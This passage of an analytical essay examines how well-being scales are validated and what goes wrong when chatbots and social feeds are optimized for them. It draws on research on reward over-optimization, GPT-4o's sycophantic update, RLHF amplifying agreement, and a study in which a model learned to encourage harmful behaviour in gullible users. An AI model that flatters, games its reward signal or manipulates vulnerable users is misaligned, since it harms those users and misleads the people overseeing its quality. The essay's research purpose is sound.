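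Alexandrova and Haybron think this procedure is reasonable in principle. Physicists had no independent way to check the first thermometers either, and improved the instruments and the concept of temperature together. But in well-being research nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else, so a poor measure can easily pass. Two scales might both correlate with money, health and friendship, one more strongly with money and the other more strongly with friendship. Both would look valid, and more statistics wouldn't show which was better.

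Life satisfaction follows income more closely than day-to-day happiness does. In a large global survey, people's reports of their feelings tracked things like having friends to count on, being treated with respect and choosing how to spend their time more closely than their ratings of their lives did. Some researchers prefer life ratings because they are more sensitive to income and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why tracking those things should make a measure better. If hedonism is true, well-being may depend less on income than people think.

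They call this habit of using statistics in place of argument "theory avoidance", and their clearest example is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, or PANAS. It asks people whether they feel things such as alert, attentive and determined, but not whether they feel joyful, sad, calm or stressed. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to shorten it until a longer list would give much the same results, so they never had to decide which moods matter most to a good life. A chatbot that made the nurse more alert would raise her score, but one that made her calmer might barely change it. Luettgau and colleagues included PANAS in their battery of questionnaires.

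As a remedy, Alexandrova and Haybron propose adding a test of what they call normative validity, meaning how well a measure reflects whatever makes the construct important to well-being. They ask psychologists to at least discuss this briefly when they publish a scale.

Psychologists reply that they aren't trained to build theories of well-being and that it's safer to stay close to reproducible results. Goodman and colleagues add that deciding which facets matter most is up to the researcher and ultimately the individual. That division of labour is fair, but a company can't train a chatbot on a score without accepting somebody's decision about what goes into it. Some validation researchers concede much of the criticism. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* argues that common practices fall short of strong tests that a scale could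 fail. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes separating the evaluation of a theory from the testing of a questionnaire.

The scales still have some use. Alexandrova and Haybron accept that PANAS may be a reasonable measure, though an opaque one. Mitchell and Alexandrova point out that validation can weed out bad scales but can't show which of the good ones is best, because there is no gold standard to compare them with.

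### Averages and unequal steps

Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant and asks users to rate their lives from 0 to 10. With version A, half the users answer 4 and half answer 8, for an average of 6. With version B, half answer 5 and half answer 6, for an average of 5.5, so version A looks better.

This assumes that each step on the scale represents the same amount of satisfaction. If the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large as each of the others, the answers 4, 5, 6 and 8 stand for 4, 7, 8 and 10. Version A now averages 7 and version B averages 7.5, even though the answers are the same. The numbers on the scale are ordinal, meaning they show the order of the answers but not the distances between them.

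Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that without further assumptions, answers on these scales can hardly ever show which of two groups is happier on average. The usual statistical methods assume that happiness follows a bell curve. Even then, the ranking is reliable only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups. A chatbot that helped some users and harmed others would break that condition.

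In the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and how happiness changes with age. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accepted that if many results can be reversed like this, research on happiness has a serious problem. Their later work gives a way to tell which results can't be reversed. For each possible score, you compare the share of people in each group who are above it. If the same group has the larger share at every score, no stretching of the scale can reverse the result. In the example, everyone using version B is above 4, compared with half the users of version A. But nobody using version B is above 6, while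 half the users of version A are. Neither group has the larger share at every score, so the result can be reversed.

Economists also reply that a result may be reversible in theory, but only if people use the scale in some bizarre way. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the scales come to having equal steps, since small departures may make no practical difference. To measure this, Kaiser and Lepinteur (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2025, revised June 2026) asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart the answers felt. They scored each person from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average score in their preferred analysis was 0.17.

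The researchers got similar results in other ways. In one test, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their height, so the researchers could see how many centimetres each step on the scale covered.

An average of 0.17 means the steps are fairly close to equal, but uneven enough to matter. The example, in which one step out of ten is three times as large as the rest, also scores 0.17. If different people stretch different steps, much of this unevenness should cancel out in a large group.

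Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being, covering about 28,000 estimates. Plausible departures from equal steps could reverse about a quarter of the results, and allowing any departure at all could reverse about 60%. About 95% of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level however the scale was stretched. Results that had only just been significant were much less robust, and most effects of feeds and chatbots are small enough to be in that group unless the trial is very large.

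Comparisons of effect sizes were less robust than findings about direction. Researchers could usually be confident that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varied a lot with the assumed spacing between scale points. This is a problem for WELLBYs, which people use for such trade-offs. A company could be fairly sure that both a feed change and a sleep programme help, but not know which helps more per pound. Bond would use several measures. In a Purdue University press release (Paul, 2019), he says people like a single summary score because "it's a really seductive thing", but that it usually isn't the best policy.

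### When the same answer means different things

Even with equal steps, a 7 from one person might mean the same as a 6 from another. *A Happy Probability* notes that international rankings of life satisfaction assume 10 out of 10 means the same to a Finn as to an American. Bond and Lang explain that a survey with only three possible answers can't show whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy. When a survey offered four or more answers, they could test whether groups used the answers in the same way. They rejected that hypothesis every time, though the test assumes a particular family of distributions.

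The high correlations that Disabato and colleagues found around the world don't show whether scores can be compared between countries. If everyone in one country answered a point lower than equally satisfied people elsewhere, the correlations within that country wouldn't change.

Standards can also change over time. Suppose the nurse rates her life 7, spends six months looking at other people's holidays on her feed, and then rates it 6. She may be less satisfied, or she may feel as she did before but now reserve 7 for a life with more travel. Such a change in standards is different from adapting to bad conditions, where her satisfaction itself changes.

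Random assignment solves part of the problem, because standards that would have drifted anyway should drift equally in both groups. But a trial can't remove drift that the product causes. Feeds and chatbots seem quite likely to cause it, since they give people new comparisons and new words for their feelings. An app that taught the nurse to notice her worries might raise her GAD-7 score without making her more anxious.

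Researchers can check for this by asking people to rate the life of an invented person, described in a few sentences, before and after the trial. If users of the feed start giving the same invented life a lower score, their standards have changed. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite evidence that how someone uses a scale is a fairly stable trait that carries over from one topic to another. If so, researchers could use people's ratings of things with a known size, such as their height, to adjust their life ratings.

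### Which scales have the most to lose

Unequal steps and shifting standards cause the most problems for general scales, because people use those scales to add up small gains across millions of users and to compare very different groups and products. A measure for night workers in one country avoids most comparisons between cultures, and people have less reason to do arithmetic with its scores.

Local scales also have similar problems. Kaiser and Lepinteur found them in 16 papers that used answer scales for other things, such as trust and attitudes to risk. McClimans's doubt about equal steps on a loneliness scale applies to the PHQ-9 too. Clinicians can partly avoid the problem by reporting how many patients cross a threshold, but they still add up the answers to get the score. Profiles have the same problem once someone treats a point of rest as worth a point of friendship.

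A loneliness scale leaves out most of life on purpose, so its users know they need other measures for the rest. People are more likely to overlook the gap when a general scale leaves out calm or friendship. However, the popular general scales have been tested on far more people than any questionnaire a company writes for its own users.

It may also be a mistake to call a scale valid without saying what it is for, a question Larroulet Philippi (2021) examines in *Valid for What?*. Some philosophers think a scale is valid if the thing it measures causes people's answers, however the scores are used. Whether or not they are right, a company has to consider the use, because a scale that easily distinguishes depressed patients from healthy people could be far too coarse to detect how a feed affects its users' well-being over a month.

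### A trial that could settle it

To find out whether the scales change together, researchers would need to run an experiment that tries to change them. They could randomly assign people to a sleep programme, a companion chatbot, a reordered feed, a cash payment or nothing. Everyone would complete two or three general well-being scales, and specific scales for sleep, loneliness and depression, at the start, after one month and after six months.

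The first survey would give each scale's loading on the general factor. If a product worked purely by raising that factor by 0.2 SD, a scale with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.16 SD and one with a loading of 0.5 by 0.10 SD. The scales should rise in the same proportions for the cash and for the chatbot. If they did, a company could use one general scale and miss very little. But if the sleep programme improved rest and made people lonelier, the general factor would be a poor guide to what products do, even if it described the differences between people well.

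The trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the usual significance level. The researchers should also ask participants to rate invented lives, to help detect changes in the standards they use. They should also collect reports from friends or records of how often people met. Goodman and colleagues think such sources might reveal kinds of well-being that questionnaires miss, although the one study they knew of that used reports from others found no sign of this.

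Even this trial couldn't show that the scales cover everything that matters, because scales that all left out the same thing could still rise and fall together perfectly. Finding such an omission would take the kind of theoretical work that Alexandrova and Haybron say psychologists avoid.

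## What happens to a well-being measure when a system optimizes it

Psychologists usually test a well-being scale on people whom nobody is trying to push towards a high score. Once a company optimizes a system for that scale, scores can rise without a matching benefit because the scores contain error, the scale leaves out something that matters, or the system changes how people answer.

### Error in the score

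Suppose the company behind the nurse's chatbot tests many versions and releases the one whose users score highest on a well-being survey. Each version's score is its true benefit plus an error, which might depend on who happened to answer that week. Suppose also that the true benefit and the error, each measured relative to the average version, are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with variances of 0.7 and 0.3. The variance of the score is then 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

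A version with a high score is probably better than average, but it has probably been lucky too. With normal distributions, the best estimate of the true benefit is the score times the covariance of benefit and score, divided by the variance of the score. Since the error is independent of the benefit, that covariance is just the variance of the benefit:

expected true benefit = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) × score = 0.7 × score

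If a version scores 2 above average, the company should expect a true benefit of 1.4. The other 0.6 is luck.

The more versions the company tests, the more the winner's score will overstate its benefit. The highest-scoring of 10 versions will have an average score of about 1.54 and an average true benefit of about 1.08. With 1,000 versions, those averages will be about 3.24 and 2.27. The gap roughly doubles, but testing more versions is still worthwhile because the true benefit also rises.

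Using several measures reduces the error. If the company averages five measures with independent errors, the variance of the error falls to 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.7 ÷ 0.76 = 0.92. But errors in questionnaires are rarely independent, because someone in a good mood will tend to answer all of them cheerfully. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.3 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.18, and the ratio rises only to 0.7 ÷ 0.88 = 0.80. An unlimited number of such measures would raise it only to 0.82, the same ratio that two measures with independent errors give. A company would therefore usually gain more by adding a different kind of evidence, such as reports from friends, than by adding a tenth questionnaire.

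This example is optimistic because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that whether strong optimization stays useful, becomes useless or does harm depends mainly on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme benefits. Suppose one version in a thousand has a bug that records skipped questions as "very satisfied" and adds 5 to its score. A company that tests 10 versions will rarely encounter the bug, but one that tests 10,000 will have about ten buggy versions, one of which will almost certainly score highest. That version's expected true benefit is about 1.08, the same as from testing only 10.

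### Reward over-optimization

AI researchers have studied this problem in chatbots for several years. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then optimize the chatbot to score well on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, who replaced human judges with a fixed reward model so they could measure "true" quality exactly. As they optimized for the scores of a second model that imitated the first, true quality rose and then stalled or fell.

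Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how far quality can rise with a given amount of feedback. They had a large language model judge pairs of replies, trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements, and used those models to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies. The achievable gain grew roughly in line with

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of judgements and *K* is how far optimization has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the feedback can't support further improvement, and the company risks optimizing for the reward model's mistakes. The pattern held, a little less tightly, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the judgements.

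If this law applied to well-being surveys, ten thousand follow-up surveys could support about four-fifths as much improvement as a million equally accurate thumbs-up ratings, since √log 10,000 is about 82% of √log 1,000,000. The real figure would probably be lower, because a survey weeks later is a much noisier guide to a single reply than an immediate judgement is.

As a system optimizes a measure, quality can rise and then fall, rise steadily, or fall from the start. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that the first pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that choose among candidate replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, however, that their analysis also includes conditions that produce the other two. A survey that overstates everybody's well-being by the same amount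 still ranks versions of a system correctly, so it does no harm as a target. The danger comes from errors that correlate with the behaviour that optimization favours.

### Goods left out of the score

Suppose the nurse lets an assistant plan her 16 free hours a week. She cares about friends, music, exercise and study, and the benefit from each is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so four hours with friends are worth only twice as much as one. Her total benefit depends on which of the four the assistant optimizes.

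| What the assistant optimizes | Hours for each good | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All four, weighted equally | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 |
| All four, with one weighted double | 9.1, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 | 7.56 |
| Three of the four | 5.3, 5.3, 5.3, 0 | 6.93 |
| Two of the four | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 5.66 |

The hours in each row are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the good with double weight gets four times as much time as each of the others.

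Doubling one weight by mistake causes a loss of 0.44, while leaving out one good causes a loss of 1.07. The nurse would have to triple a weight to do as much damage as leaving a good out. This is encouraging for people who favour profiles, because it suggests that a user who can't decide whether rest should count for 52% or 60% can pick either, although leaving friendship out is much worse.

The company might not notice the loss. If the nurse starts with an equal split and the assistant then optimizes only exercise and study, the score for those two rises from 4 to 5.66, but her total benefit falls from 8 to 5.66. If she instead starts with one hour each of exercise and study and seven each of friends and music, her total rises from 7.29 to 8 before it falls, and a short trial could easily cover only the rise.

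Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person always prefers more of each good, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one good can increase only if another decreases. The system optimizes a proxy that leaves out at least one of the goods. If the optimization converges, the system reduces every omitted good to its minimum, because any resources left in those goods could be used to increase a good in the proxy.

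That needn't be a disaster. The nurse's well-being can't fall below 5.66, because she can't spend less than zero hours with friends. The theorem also reaches a stronger conclusion, that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's well-being below any level you name, but this requires two more conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough. Debt or illness might come closer to this than a lack of music.

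Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the feed optimizes, the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so in practice the goods left out are likely to be the ones that matter most to users.

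The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the goods compete. Time spent on exercise can't go to friends, but better sleep might make the nurse better company, so an app that optimized only her sleep might help her friendships too. The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimizing the same proxy for as long as it can, but companies sometimes stop or change course.

Even small mistakes in the weights can lead a system badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that this can happen when a system gets even a little credit for something that is useful only as a step towards something else. Suppose making a new friend is worth 100 points, but the nurse has a chance to make one only about once a year. The chatbot also gets 5 points for each weekly session in which she practises small talk. Practising all year earns 260 points and making a friend earns 100,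 so if she can't do both, the chatbot will score higher by keeping her practising. A profile that includes money, which matters mostly for what it makes possible, could have the same problem.

### Influence on the answers

A system that talks to people can also change what they report. If the chatbot tells the nurse how admirable her life is just before a survey arrives, she may answer 8 instead of 7 even though nothing else has changed. Someone who thinks well-being is just life satisfaction might count this as a real gain if it lasted, but most people would want to know whether the praise was true.

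The best-known example of a chatbot pleasing people at their expense is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too flattering and agreeable. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

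The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had individually looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of many changes made at once, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial had relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward signal also came from thumbs-up ratings, so the trial measured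 much the same thing as the training target and was unlikely to reveal the problem.

In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice users later regret, but less with flattery they never recognize.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on people's preferences can make a chatbot agree with users more often. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and the reward model gives agreeing replies one point more than correcting ones. With *β* = 1, the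 share of agreeing replies rises to 40%, because 0.2 × 2.72 ÷ (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) ≈ 0.40. With *β* = 2, it rises to 65%. If the reward model had given correcting replies one point more instead, the share would have fallen to 8% with *β* = 1.

To test whether real reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake or replies that correct it, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. They generated 64 replies of each kind for every question. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. When the researchers selected replies by reward, stronger selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. They suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when users rate replies to their own questions, as they do with a thumbs-up.

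An AI's agreement can also affect what people do next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

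Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Afterwards they answered questions on seven-point scales.

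| Rating after the live conversation | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 |

In the experiments with imagined disputes, sycophantic replies had larger effects on people's feeling that they were in the right and on their willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

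A company that chose between these two chatbots by users' ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to make up with each other. It is less certain whether that chatbot would also leave them worse off. The researchers measured intentions just after one conversation, and some participants in the third experiment may have been in the right. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers found that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

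An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, some of these users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their personalities and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving well with almost everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers deliberately made these users gullible, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how common it is in real products.

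None of these researchers trained a model on a well-being questionnaire. The WHO-5 covers the last two weeks, so one flattering reply should change a WHO-5 score less than it changes a thumbs-up rating. But over hundreds of conversations, a companion chatbot could change how the nurse thinks and talks about her life. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* generally favours well-being metrics but warns that optimizing only for survey answers will probably fail.

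### Why delayed outcomes are hard to train on

Anderson and colleagues propose rewarding the chatbot for how people are doing weeks later. But a survey score at the end of the month is noisy. It also doesn't show which of the month's replies affected how people are doing, which AI researchers call a credit-assignment problem.

Suppose a new style of reply would raise life satisfaction by 0.1 points over 300 replies, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. A company would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect this effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If each reply contributed equally, it would need about 565 million people in each group to detect the effect of a single reply. Thumbs-up ratings are far easier to learn from, since about 1,600 ratings in each group would be enough to detect a rise in approval from 50% to 55%. Delayed surveys can therefore help a company choose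 between two versions of a chatbot, but they are of little use for training it on individual replies.

Technology companies have a similar problem with commercial outcomes. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that tests a new recommendation algorithm by whether users are still subscribed after 90 days. New users join over twelve weeks, so when managers review the test in month four, they have the final result for only about a third of users, but they know how much everyone used the service in the first week. They can either wait or use a surrogate index, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-run measures and other information about users.

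A surrogate index is another proxy, and optimization can break the relationship it relies on. Suppose that people who send few messages at 4 a.m. usually sleep better. A sleep app could improve its predicted results by making messages harder to send at that hour, even if its users still lay awake. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a more cautious recommendation method that treats early signals as imperfect clues to the final outcome. Anderson and colleagues warn that someone still has to specify the right outcome, although filling in the gaps between surveys helps with credit assignment.

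### Limits instead of targets

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system can keep every omitted good at its present level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, provided the proxy values the remaining goods correctly. Companies can rarely do this, but setting a rough minimum for each omitted good may be enough. Suppose the nurse's assistant optimizes exercise and study but must leave at least two hours each for friends and music. Her total benefit is 2√6 + 2√2 ≈ 7.73, compared with 5.66 without the minimum and 8 at best. Even a minimum of one hour each gives 7.29. The first few hours spent on a good add the most benefit, so a minimum well below the ideal can still prevent most of the loss.

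A limit protects only goods that somebody has thought of and can measure. Optimization will also tend to push the system up to the limit, where mistakes in measuring the protected good matter most. Shapira and colleagues propose a limit on sycophancy, under which training must not make a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. This amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree. In the example with *β* = 1, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%.

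They prove that their penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while meeting the limit, but they haven't tested it in practice. The penalty needs software to detect agreement, which is hard to detect when a reply endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may agree in ways the detector misses. The limit also leaves in place any sycophancy the model had to begin with.

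### Held-out measures

A company can also keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent replies. A drift from a healthy value near 1 towards zero is a warning. Correlation can miss some failures, such as training that raises everyone's survey answers by the same amount without helping anybody. The paper's other test would catch this because it compares how far the two rewards have risen since training began.

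The held-out measure must not share the target's bias. OpenAI's trial with users failed because people tend to like flattery, whether they are giving a thumbs-up or choosing between replies. The nurse's company might do better to ask her sister how often the two of them speak.

A check also gradually becomes a target if the company keeps using it to choose which version to release. If the company tests fifty versions of the chatbot and releases the one with the best loneliness scores, it is optimizing for those scores, even though it never trained on them. It should at least retest the winner on new users, so that luck in the first test doesn't inflate the final result.

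### Stopping early and changing the measure

Another remedy is to optimize less, because true benefit often rises before it falls as optimization increases. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions highly capable systems pursuing a fixed but mistaken objective produce catastrophic outcomes, and that constraining their capabilities by the right amount can make the outcomes valuable instead. Aouad and colleagues' rule of thumb for chatbots is to let optimization grow only with the logarithm of the amount of feedback.

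To know when to stop optimizing a measure, a company usually needs another measure that it trusts more. Stopping early also does little about influence. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, even weak optimization increases sycophancy if the reward model favours agreement on average. The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed appeared within a few rounds of training.

Changing the measure regularly can help with omissions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating it so that it always includes the goods where a small increase would currently help most. If the nurse is down to one hour a week with friends, friendship should go back into the measure. This guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to respond. If the system can also hold the other goods constant at each step, the process eventually reaches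 the best possible allocation.

Frequent changes to the measure make results harder to compare over time and may bring little benefit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round improves performance less than the one before. Changing the measure also doesn't help if the new one has the same weakness as the old one. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with a question about conversation quality would probably still end up with a sycophantic chatbot, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated sycophantic replies higher for quality.

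## Does improving one measure help or harm the others? Evidence from social media feeds

YouTube and Facebook have both changed what their feeds optimize, at least partly for their users' sake. YouTube began adding responses to satisfaction surveys to its target around 2015, and Facebook adopted a new target in 2018 that it justified with research on well-being. Neither company has published how the change affected its users' well-being. Researchers have since found ways to alter feeds without the companies' help, and their recent experiments provide much better evidence of what else changes when one measure improves.

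### Facebook's meaningful interactions

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs both companies' changes from public statements. Facebook's change began with research on how people use social media. In December 2017, two of its researchers wrote that messaging friends and commenting on their posts can be good for people, while reading posts without interacting may make them feel worse. An academic review that year had reached a similar conclusion and suggested that passive scrolling does harm by causing envy. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions."

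To find out which interactions were meaningful, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users about the most meaningful content they had seen. A panel can't rate every post, so engineers trained a model to predict which posts would lead a particular user to a meaningful interaction, and the feed ranked those posts higher. Zuckerberg told investors that related changes to video recommendations had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the company was evidently willing to give up some engagement. But as Stray points out, it had inferred the link between these interactions and well-being from earlier research, and it published no evaluation of the results.

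*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show how the company scored interactions. A like earned one point; a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five; and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The company then adjusted these points with multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

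Suppose the nurse's sister posts a holiday photo that gets 60 likes and two long comments, while a local news page posts about hospital parking charges and gets 10 likes and 20 furious comments. Before any multipliers, the photo scores 60 + 2 × 30 = 120 points and the parking story scores 10 + 20 × 30 = 610. Each comment adds 30 points whether it is part of a conversation or a quarrel.

Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of the change. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that a divisive post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments while articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's own data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on political content and news. The people who supply a feed's posts can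 learn what its target rewards, which is a weakness that a chatbot's target mostly lacks.

The change worked by some of the company's own measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

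The documents also show that Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. Because the new score was meant both to benefit users and to keep them active, it was hard to correct when those aims conflicted. In 2020 staff tried to help users by proposing to remove a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook had already done this for political and health content, where early tests had reduced the spread of falsehoods. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it greatly reduced meaningful social interactions.

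Hagey and Horwitz report complaints, content and company surveys, but no measure of well-being, so none of this shows that users became unhappier. Some of the complaints came from publishers who had lost traffic, and Facebook replied that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. The documents do show fairly clearly that the score rewarded a lot of interaction that few people would call meaningful.

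Facebook has since adjusted its 2018 formula. By September 2020 a reaction emoji was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 2018 formula is still in use in 2026.

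### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube's change was based less on psychology. In the early 2010s one of its engineers, Cristos Goodrow, persuaded the company to optimize watch time instead of views. He reasoned that people are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and in 2016 alone its engineers found around 150 small changes that increased watch time, some by as little as 0.2%.

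Stray doubts that watch time tracks happiness, and cites research finding that people with imperfect control over their television viewing watch more than they think is good for them and are worse off for it. YouTube came to a similar view and began asking users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains that platforms usually train a model on such answers to predict how each user would respond, then add the prediction to the ranking score alongside clicks and likes. YouTube's engineers described such a system in 2019, with one group of objectives for engagement and another for satisfaction.

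YouTube hasn't said how much satisfaction rose. The only figures Stray found concern a related decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents". Watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change. This is one anecdote from an executive, but it suggests that a three-week test can show a loss when the longer-term effect is a gain.

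YouTube still says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction, and its help pages still list satisfaction surveys among the signals it uses. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, which reports an interview with the company's Todd Beaupré, also notes that watch time isn't the only measure that matters.

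But being satisfied with a video is very different from being satisfied with one's life. The nurse could give the highest rating to every video she watched until two in the afternoon and still wish she had gone to bed at noon. YouTube has never claimed that its surveys measure well-being, and Stray complains that the company hasn't explained what they are a proxy for.

### How much difference a feed could make

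Experiments in which people give up social media altogether help put the effects of smaller changes in perspective. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. In the first, deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections raised people's subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). In the second, deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. A study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, an effect of similar size.

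These effects are small. If WHO-5 scores have an SD of 20, a gain of 0.09 SD is 1.8 points. Moving one answer up one step adds four points, so the gain is as if slightly under half of the people moved a single answer up one step.

Partnership on AI notes that deactivating Facebook in the 2018 experiment also made people slightly less polarized, so two desirable things improved together. People who leave Facebook lose their friends' news as well as the envy and the arguments, so a small overall effect could be the sum of larger ones in opposite directions. Reordering a feed could therefore do more than removing it, though one would normally expect it to do less.

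### Five new ways to rank a feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest test of alternative feeds. The researchers invited others to propose ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, X and Reddit were about to show them. The extension sent these posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others.

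The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings, which ran for up to about six months around the 2024 US presidential election:

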